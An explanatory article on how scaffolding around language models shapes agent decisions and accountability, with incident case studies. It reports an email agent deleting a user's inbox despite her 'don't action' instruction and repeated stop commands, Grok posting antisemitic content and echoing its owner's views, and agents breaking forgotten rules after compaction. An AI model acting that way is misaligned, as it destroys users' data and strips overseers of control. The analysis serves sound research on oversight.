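# How scaffolding and tool layers come to make decisions for AI agents

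## What a scaffold is and what it means for part of an agent to decide

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over several steps. The model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is all the software around the model. It builds the model's input, reads its output, and carries out the actions specified there, such as looking up an order, sending an email or changing a file. It then feeds the results back to the model as new text, and it ends the run. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known scaffolds for programming.

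All the information the model receives about a task, and every action it takes, passes through this software. A shop that buys an agent to handle refunds may not realise that, along with a model's judgement, it is buying a search ranking, a spending threshold and a rule for when to give up. Any of these three can change what a customer receives. This raises the question of which parts of an agent make its decisions, and who is responsible for them.

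Researchers have not settled on a word for the software, though most recent papers say "harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's input; and controls such as limits and verification. All four must operate while the task runs, which excludes the "evaluation harness", a program that grades an agent afterwards.

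Other writers divide the software around the model into two parts, but they divide it differently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for everything that happens later. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), the harness runs the loop and the scaffold adds tools, memory and planning modules. Under either division, a refund can go wrong because of a fault in either part, so the broad sense of "scaffold", which covers both, suits questions about decisions better. A component is one part of a scaffold, such as a search tool or a checker. The integrator builds the scaffold around a model, and the deployer puts the resulting agent to use. One firm may do both.

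### One refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, a common example in the field that also appears in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. A customer writes that headphones bought 34 days ago have stopped working and asks for the 80 euros back. The shop and its settings are invented, but the mechanisms are common, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe most of them in their developer documentation.

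The scaffold builds the context, which is the text the model gets at one step. Apart from its training, this is the model's only source of information about the task at that step. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the first context holds the system prompt, the tool definitions, any conversation history and the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the maker or operator of a product places before the user's messages. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles its system prompt from six modules, including a persona, memory from earlier sessions and behavioural rules.

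The shop's refund policy runs to sixty pages, too long to include each time, so the scaffold uses retrieval, which means it searches the policy and passes the best-matching passages to the model. In this example, the passage on the 30-day return window ranks first, and the passage giving faulty goods two years ranks fourth. If the integrator set the scaffold to pass three passages, the model doesn't receive the one on faulty goods, and the customer appears to be four days late. With a fourth passage, the model has the rule that gives the customer a good claim. The example assumes four passages for now.

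**Calling the model.** Many products use more than one model, and routing is the choice of which model or tool handles a request. This shop sends messages containing the word "complaint" to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. The customer was polite and never used the word, so the cheap model answers. It reads the four passages, concludes that the headphones qualify, and outputs a request to call a tool named "refund" with the order number and the amount. The request is only text, so no money has moved yet.

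**Routing the tool call.** The scaffold matches the tool name in the model's text to a piece of code and prepares to run it. The name "refund" might run code that returns money to the customer's card or code that issues store credit. The integrator, not the model, chose which code the name runs.

**Checking the action.** Validation means checking a proposed action or answer before it takes effect, and blocking or returning it if it fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a case similar to the refund one, in which a support agent has a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and waits until a person or a policy approves or rejects it. Our shop sends every refund above 50 euros to a supervisor.

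A rejection also affects what the agent does next. In Anthropic's system, the model receives a rejection message as the result of its call, then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. If an 80 euro refund is rejected, the agent could offer 50 euros instead, which needs nobody's approval. A check's position also affects whether it runs. OpenAI warns that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle can therefore issue an unchecked refund unless the integrator attaches a check to the refund tool itself.

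**Updating memory.** Once the supervisor approves, the scaffold adds the result to the history and saves a note for later conversations. Long histories also need compaction, which replaces older parts with a shorter summary to save space. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* tests whether the context has grown past the threshold for this. In both steps, the software decides which facts to keep. If the saved note reads "refund given outside 30-day window" and leaves out the fault, the next time this customer writes, the model will see that they got an exception but not the reason for it.

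**Stopping.** The run ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when it hits a limit. Anthropic lets developers cap the rounds of tool use and the money spent, and sets neither cap by default. In a short example session in its documentation, the model repairs failing tests, and a cap of two rounds would have ended the session before the edit. A tight cap at the shop could end the run after the order lookup but before the refund. Somebody also has to decide whether an unfinished run closes the customer's ticket or hands it to a person.

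### The scaffold as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, compress this cycle into a definition. A scaffold is a triple of procedures $(C, U, T)$ that runs a model $m$ on a task $x$. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, which contains the history, files, plan, condition of the environment and remaining budget. As long as $T(s_t) = 0$, the scaffold goes round again. Each round starts with $C$ building the context $c_t$ out of the state:

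$$c_t = C(s_t)$$

The model then produces an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the model's probability distribution over possible responses. The tilde means that the action is a draw from it, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. Last, $U$ executes the action, which yields an observation $o_t$ and a new state:

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$$

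$T$ then determines whether to stop. In the refund case, the number of policy passages belongs to $C$. The meaning of "refund", the approval check and the saved note belong to $U$, and the cap on rounds belongs to $T$.

In the middle expression, the model's action is conditioned on $c_t$ and not on $s_t$. The state may include the faulty-goods passage, a photograph of the broken headphones and three years of orders, but none of it affects the action unless $C$ copies it into the context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, add that the model keeps no memory from one step to the next beyond what the scaffold puts into the next context. A model can ask for more information by calling a search tool, and a better model may do so more often. But $U$ runs that search, $C$ passes on the result, and something in the context must first suggest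 that information is missing.

The definition takes the model as given, but a scaffold that routes between models, as the shop's does, also chooses $m$. $U$ can also call a model, for instance to write a summary, and Wang and colleagues count such calls as the scaffold's work even when the same model makes them. So a scaffold can do more than mechanical work. The effects of the model and scaffold can't be fully separated either, because some of an agent's results come from the particular pairing of the two, which researchers call an interaction effect.

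### Causing, selecting and having the right to select

A sentence like "the scaffold decided to refuse the refund" can make three quite different claims.

Saying that the scaffold decided to refuse the customer may mean only that it caused the refusal, in the sense that the customer would have got the money if some component had worked differently. Many things are causes in this sense. If the payment service goes down for an hour and the run hits its cap while waiting, the outage caused the refusal, but nobody would say that the outage decided anything.

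A component selects only when several outputs are open to it and its design picks one according to features of the case. The policy search and the router both do this. Software can do nearly all the selecting in an agent even when the results are credited to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited the benchmark ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The task is to fetch every page of a data set from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. The original scaffold handled the retries, paging, duplicates and submission, which left the model to fill in a template. Two frontier models scored 97.5 each, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

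The scoring was only part of the problem. It graded format and gave invented records the same mark as true ones, but seven models running under the original scaffold also submitted byte-for-byte identical files, so even a scorer that compared the records with the truth gave them all the same score. When the researchers let the models make the choices and also scored against the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.000.

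Nobody has a stake in whether a program removes duplicate rows. People could reasonably dispute whether a customer with broken headphones on day 34 is late. A component is normatively active if its design settles, in some cases, which of several such disputable outcomes the agent brings about. (This is a descriptive label and not an established term, and telling which components earn it takes tests of its own.)

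The integrator who wrote the 50-euro threshold could list every result in advance, so it seems right to say that the integrator did the selecting and the rule selects nothing. This is less convincing for a search ranking or a summary that a model writes. The integrator picked the method without being able to say what it would do with this customer's message, and the selection happens when the message arrives.

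The remaining sense of "decides" is about who has the right to decide. The economist Herbert Simon defined authority as the right to choose what an organisation, or some part of it, does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, start from that definition and ask why people who have the right so often lack control. The shop's supervisor has the right to grant or refuse a large refund, but nobody gave the policy search any such right.

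### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority is the right to decide and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three projects that look identical at first. At least one is so bad that neither person would choose a project without knowing more. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior learns the value of every project with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$; otherwise, they learn nothing.

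If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because it has some expected value for her and she would risk choosing something worse on her own. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability $(1-E)e$.

If $E = 0.2$ and $e = 0.9$, the subordinate's choice goes through in 72% of cases ($(1-E)e = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$), even though the superior can overrule any proposal. The superior makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and in the remaining 8% there is no project.

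How much profit she loses this way depends on how closely their aims agree. Let $B$ be her profit from her own favourite, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $B$ she can expect from his favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she expects $EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$, which is $0.92B$ when $\alpha = 1$ and $0.56B$ when $\alpha = 0.5$. So a subordinate with much real authority does no harm if he wants what she wants. Overload and urgency lower $E$, and she also investigates less when the subordinate investigates more.

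In the shop, the supervisor holds formal authority over large refunds. The same arithmetic applies if she has time to fully investigate one case in five and the agent makes a definite proposal in nine cases out of ten. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this reasoning to AI advice to managers, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the person also needs time and competence.

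The model applies to software only as an imperfect analogy. The subordinate in the model benefits privately from his favourite project and bears the burden of his own effort. He tries harder when the superior is less likely to overrule him, which is one of the paper's two main arguments for delegating. A search ranking has no preferences, and it makes no extra effort when no one is supervising it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) faced this problem when they adapted the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their AI bears no burden of effort, and when it learns the payoffs it identifies the project its owner prefers. They can make it biased, but the bias is a fixed chance of recommending a worse project and involves no motive. Only the human employee in their version has private interests.

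The part that applies to a component is that people who lack information tend to endorse whatever reaches them. The interests involved are those of the people behind the component. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that agents shift the main leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. For example, if "refund" turns out to mean store credit, the shop benefits, not the software.

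The model fits loosely in two further places. The first gives the supervisor more control than the model implies, and the second gives her less. Approval is automatic in the model only because an uninformed superior would rather approve than do nothing. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that, if some proposals would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses evidence ruling those out. A supervisor who refuses every refund that comes without a photograph of the fault has some real control, even if she investigates nothing herself. The superior in the model also always knows that there is a proposal in front of her. The shop's supervisor does not see policy passages that the search left out, so she cannot overrule a choice she doesn't know was made. For a component like the search, $E$ is close to zero, and the formula gives about 0.9 instead of 0.72.

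### Accountability, cause and blame

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI agent, this means an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, and can be challenged on it and face consequences.

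In the earlier example with the setting at three passages, the model never reads the rule on faulty goods and refuses the refund. An engineer can look for the cause by running the request again with four passages, several times because the model's output varies. If the refunds now go through, the setting made the difference. The customer cannot learn from this whom to complain to. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of accountability, which has three parts: establishing facts and assigning causality, standards for judging conduct, and the capacity to sanction it. These parts can exist separately. If a consumer authority can make the shop explain itself and repay the money, the shop is accountable for the refusal, even if nobody works out which component produced it.

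Blame is a judgment that somebody acted wrongly, and accountability does not require that judgment. Bovens says that consequences must be possible, but observes that forums often judge favourably and sometimes reward the people they judge. If the shop showed that it had carefully tested the three-passage setting on thousands of past requests, the authority might accept this and order only the repayment. Someone who had little control can also be blamed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* raises this worry about ceremonial approval, where the human who signs may end up responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully influence. The supervisor with time for one case in five is in roughly that position.

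The policy search cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense. His actors are individuals or organisations, and a ranking formula has no conduct to justify and cannot face consequences. The accountable party is therefore always a person or organisation, such as the integrator who set the number of passages, the deployer who accepted the default, or perhaps an earlier supplier. Detailed records help to identify them, but Bovens insists that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A shop could log every passage its search returned. The log would not help the customer with the broken headphones unless someone had the authority to demand it and act on what it showed.

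## Claude Code and Grok: changed settings and instructions around a product's model

The customer in the refund example could not see the setting that cost them 80 euros. Two real products have gone wrong in a similar way, and in both cases the company publicly attributed the problem to the software around the model. Anthropic published its explanation for Claude Code in April 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published explanations in May and July 2025 for Grok, its chatbot that replies to users on X. Each company had built both the model and the scaffold itself.

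### Three changes to Claude Code

From early March 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. None of them altered the models, and developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

The earliest change was to the default for a setting called effort, which controls roughly how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better work, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. In the notation of the previous section, the scaffold sends effort alongside the context $c_t$, not as part of it, and effort changes $\pi_m$, the distribution of responses to that context.

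On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted the loss in quality. A dialog box announced the change, and users could return to high effort with a command. After users complained, Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the old default, and it now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

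The caching bug was an accident. Anthropic stores recently processed context in a cache, which makes the next call cheaper and faster. After a session has been idle for over an hour, the cached copy is gone and the model must process the whole history again. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to shorten that history by removing old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, it kept removing old reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

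The model therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. (Compaction can do similar damage when a summary drops a user's instruction.) Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant removals also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people's allowances ran out early.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One changed how an internal server queued messages. The other changed how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Idle sessions were common for the developer Willison (2026), who in *An update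 on recent Claude Code quality reports* counted eleven open at once and estimated spending more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

The remaining change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April because Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tends to be wordy. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limited most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give results for the others, so the figure is a poor guide to how much quality fell in ordinary work.

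A length limit can affect more than style, because the text between tool calls stays in the history, where the model can use it later. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* argued that a model told not to narrate its deliberation skips the text that would have revealed a mismatch. The user also reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced removal.

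Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

### What users' own logs showed

Claude Code stores transcripts of its sessions on the user's computer. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) argues that this did more for outside accountability than any changelog could, since it gave users a record of the agent's behaviour. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April with an analysis of these transcripts, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted a version of the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the username benvanik (2026).

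The data come from 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited up to 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The dataset is large, but it all comes from one group's work on four projects, and Claude produced the analysis. Most of the January logs were gone. The early baseline is also small, since the published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the later one. During March, Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across more projects, so the work changed along with the tool. From 5 March, Claude Code gradually stopped logging the text of the reasoning, so Claude estimated its length from a signature attached to each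 block. The estimate is probably decent, since the two correlated at 0.97 in the 7,146 blocks that had both.

One measure, a script that catches evasive phrases such as "good stopping point", is almost useless for comparing the periods before and after 8 March. It fired 173 times after that date and never before, but Vanik had added each phrase after an incident in which the model used it, so the script was bound to fit the bad period better than the good one.

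The dates in the audit fit badly with Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ describes the symptoms as aligning closely with them. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before the effort change. The caching bug began only six days before the logs end, and the length limit came after the audit was finished. Laurenzo also said that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests. The audit is decent evidence that something changed for these users in February, but it only weakly supports Anthropic's explanation.

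Claude Code did change in at least two ways that month. It gained a new model, Opus 4.6, and on 9 February it switched by default to adaptive thinking, in which the model chooses how long to reason on each turn. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave that date in a reply on Hacker News, posting as bcherny. He also said that the model was still doing the missing reasoning and that it just wasn't displayed.

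In a later post, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user, who had requested high effort in every session. The turns in which the model had invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off for now. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting poor results.

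Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes in Anthropic's account. It would also be hard to classify as a "model" or "scaffold" cause, because the scaffold turns the mode on and the model then decides to skip the reasoning. A new model also arrived in the same month, so it isn't possible to separate the model's effects from the scaffold's using the logs.

### Two sets of instructions for Grok

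Grok replies publicly when a user on X tags @grok in a post. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The added text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said in the statement, also quoted by IT-Online, that the change broke its internal policies and that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes.

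The problem lasted a few hours. xAI did not name the person responsible or, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, explain how the change could at first go unnoticed. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time the company restored the earlier prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

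Over the 4 July weekend, xAI deliberately changed Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that, under the new instructions, Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of its explanation. A fuller copy, on a web page titled *groks instructies*, gives the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which xAI called independent of the underlying language model. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 pm the next day, about 16 hours later.

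"Upstream" here refers to code that helps prepare the model's input, so in the earlier notation the fault was in $C$. The update appended old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, to distrust mainstream authority and media, to mention any related news, and to reply like a human in the tone of the post it was answering. xAI tested which parts mattered by ablation (removing pieces and rerunning the system), the method Anthropic later used on its own prompt, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two were about matching a post's tone and keeping replies engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok favour agreeing with a thread over refusing to join in, so it reinforced hate speech already in the thread.

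xAI then deleted the appended text, restructured the system, and tested it on simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. It also said that it would publish the new system prompt.

Some evidence supports this explanation. xAI says other services that used its Grok models were not affected, which is what one would expect if the fault lay in the bot's own input. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, and matching the tone of a thread doesn't explain those very well. xAI also calls the appended instructions "deprecated" without explaining where they came from, though somebody had written them for Grok to follow. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* shows that the prompts published in May already told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appears in July's appended text. The line xAI had added on purpose a few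 days earlier pushed Grok in much the same direction as the ones it says it added by accident, but xAI's account doesn't discuss that line.

The *New York Times* tested how the deliberate prompts affected Grok's answers, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. By the 11 July version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and pointed to the left under the 6 July prompt. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompts could not override everything the model had learned in training. A business version without these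 instructions gave more neutral answers.

A week after the MechaHitler posts, xAI described two more faults in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion on something, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. It had not been instructed to do either. In both cases, the model's reasoning led it to search, and its answer drew on the results. xAI addressed both faults by editing the prompt, but this doesn't prove that the prompt caused them.

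### Who chose, and who could see

A default sets the effort level for everyone who doesn't change it. Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, made it the default for all users of the two affected models, and found that most of them kept it. This may mean that most people were content with faster answers. Cherny said that medium was the best balance for most users and that Anthropic's principle is to avoid changing settings on users' behalf.

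Many users may instead have stayed on medium because they didn't notice the change or couldn't reverse it. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, one user said they were unaware of the new default until output quality collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day repairing the results. Another complained that there was no way to set the effort of sub-agents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that people on the Pro versions of the desktop app and of Cowork, a related Anthropic product, could not change the default. The share of users who stayed on medium is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted. A better measure would be how many switched down to medium after Anthropic restored the high default.

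Outsiders also doubted the stated reason. Less reasoning shortens waits for users and saves Anthropic computing power, so either motive could explain the change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link to a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said after the postmortem that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but didn't give this as the cause. Vanik's report calculates that his March usage would have cost $42,121 at pay-as-you-go rates, compared with his $400 subscription. *The Claude Code Nerf* concludes from the gap that a company selling a fixed-price service will eventually scale it back quietly. Anthropic does have a financial incentive to reduce computing, although the $42,121 reflects list prices rather than Anthropic's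 own costs, and that March was an unusually heavy month.

The people who read Grok's replies had even less say. They chose none of the changes, and many had never tagged the bot. An unnamed person at xAI made the May change. The instruction added in early July was company policy, and it came after Musk publicly complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The old lines returned on 7 July, apparently without anyone deciding to bring them back, though someone had chosen their content earlier.

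Grok's readers also had less chance of noticing a problem, because they had no test to run on an answer about which political side is more violent. A programmer can often discover a bad edit by running the code, although a commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated pipelines the damage may only surface several tasks later.

Publishing the prompts helped. Czopek could quote the July instruction because xAI had put it on GitHub, and the *Times* needed old prompts for its comparison. But a published prompt is only one part of the context. In July, separate code attached the old instructions, so a reader who checked the file on GitHub could easily have missed the problem. Claude Code's users could learn about the effort setting from a dialog box and, Anthropic says, a changelog entry. They had no notice of the caching bug because Anthropic itself didn't know about it. On the length limit,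 one commenter asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the system prompt has changed. Users objected to undisclosed changes again in June 2026, over hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

### Does blaming the scaffold clarify responsibility or deflect it?

For Willison, the main lesson of the Claude Code episode was that "the models themselves were not to blame" and that bugs in a scaffold can be very complicated. If the fault is in the scaffold, developers who call the models through the API can stop worrying, and the company can reverse a setting in a day, which it could not do with training. The claim can also be tested by running the same model with and without the line in question. In a small example of this, Anthropic found that the line setting a length limit hurt two different models by the same amount. Because Anthropic owns the scaffold, saying that the scaffold failed is also an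 admission of its own fault. The company named its decision on effort, gave its reasons and said that it had chosen wrongly.

Users who felt misled had grounds too. Nolan describes weeks in which Anthropic implied in its replies that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible for any problems. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said it had fully documented the issues' specific technical causes, but its postmortem leaves out adaptive thinking. Its assurance that "we never intentionally degrade our models" covers only the models, not the Claude Code product that people pay for. In March, Anthropic intentionally lowered the quality of the product's work in exchange for speed, without changing the model.

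xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" has a similar weakness. It is right that the model had not changed overnight. But the text was harmful only because this model responded to it by praising Hitler, and a differently trained one might have ignored the tone of the thread and refused. xAI's statement includes no run of the same lines on another model, so the size of the model's own contribution is unknown. Calling the May change "unauthorized" does more to deflect. It presents the incident as one person's breach, when the company had left the politics of a public chatbot open to an edit that nobody reviewed.

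On the evidence, Anthropic's account clarifies more than it hides, mainly because it explains who decided what and why. xAI was precise about the wording of Grok's instructions but vague about the people involved. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published on US senator John Hickenlooper's website, sought the missing information by asking which of the checks promised in May xAI had put in place and whether the company had followed a different process for the July update.

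## An instruction lost when an agent's history was summarised

Anthropic and xAI each traced their faults to a change in, for example, a default setting or a line in a prompt. In February 2026 an email agent went badly wrong after moving from a small inbox to a large one, with no reported change to its software.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it access to her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February she posted on X that it had started deleting her inbox anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts.

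In her screenshot, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what the agent is doing. Over the next three minutes she tells it not to do that, then to stop, then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent keeps issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to bin everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Accounts differ on how much email she lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete email.

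Yue herself blamed compaction. The same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, but the real one was so large that the scaffold had to summarise the agent's history, and she said her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but her posts show the agent's commands and not the summary, so nobody else can check it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed. They arrived when the agent was already deleting, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them. Perhaps the scaffold held new messages back until the run ended, which would be a separate fault.

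### How a summary replaces the history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every email an agent opens and every command it runs adds to the history. When the history nears the limit, the scaffold compacts it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the limit.

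Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the process out in symbols. At the $t$-th compaction the context has four parts: a fixed prompt $P$, which the scaffold never compresses; the previous summary $M_{t-1}$, if there is one; the history $H_t$ since that summary; and the latest exchange $R_t$. The scaffold asks a model, usually the one already doing the task, to write a new summary $M_t$. It then throws away $M_{t-1}$ and $H_t$, and the agent carries on from

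$$P \oplus M_t \oplus R_t$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one text after another.

Summarisation leaves an instruction in $P$ intact, but an instruction in $H_t$ can affect later actions only if the summariser includes it in $M_t$ or the agent can find it elsewhere, such as in a file. The next summary starts from $M_t$, so a rule omitted once usually stays missing until the user repeats it. Min and Chen report that OpenClaw can also keep some messages from the start of a conversation. Even if Yue's version did this, it might not have preserved her instruction, because her message began "Check this inbox too" and so probably wasn't the first.

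The summariser's job is to let the work continue. Salle and colleagues prompted their models to include whatever would help with that, such as what the agent has done, which files it is changing and what comes next. Min and Chen collected 29 summarisation prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included instructions to record decisions or next steps. For Yue's inbox, a good summary by this standard would list the messages already read, the ones that look like junk and the next batch to open. None of that work depends on the sentence about waiting for approval. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules are lost first because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly. Better wording may not be enough to fix this, since their prompt also included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many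 of them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Lost in Context Compaction*, that summaries hardly grow with the history. On one set of agent histories, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used about 670 tokens to summarise a history of 10,000 tokens, and about 860 to summarise one of 100,000. On the same set, summaries kept roughly 90% of users' rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew. Most summarisers were more likely to drop a rule if it came early in the history, probably because it was then further from the request for a summary.

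### Nine rules, before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often a lost rule leads to a forbidden action. In each scenario, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It does some ordinary work, then gets a request it can't fulfil without breaking the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The request includes everything needed to carry it out, and the agent must answer with a single tool call. A program then checks the call for the forbidden effect, which in this example is a recipient outside the company's domain. The tools are simulated, so the calls have no real effects.

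Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Three of the conditions involve an attacker, so they don't apply to an accident like Yue's. Each of the other four has 189 episodes.

When the full history was in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke a rule in 30% of episodes. When nobody had stated a rule, they took the action that the rule would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction brought back about two-thirds of the violations that the rules had been preventing.

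Violation rates after compaction varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%, GPT-5.4-mini 41%, Qwen3.6-27B 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 19%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 4% and GLM-5.1 at zero. DeepSeek's rate was only 37% with no rule, and Chen infers that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the difference is 16 violations against 10, which could easily be chance.

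The kind of rule mattered a great deal. Each figure below rests on 21 episodes before compaction and 21 after it.

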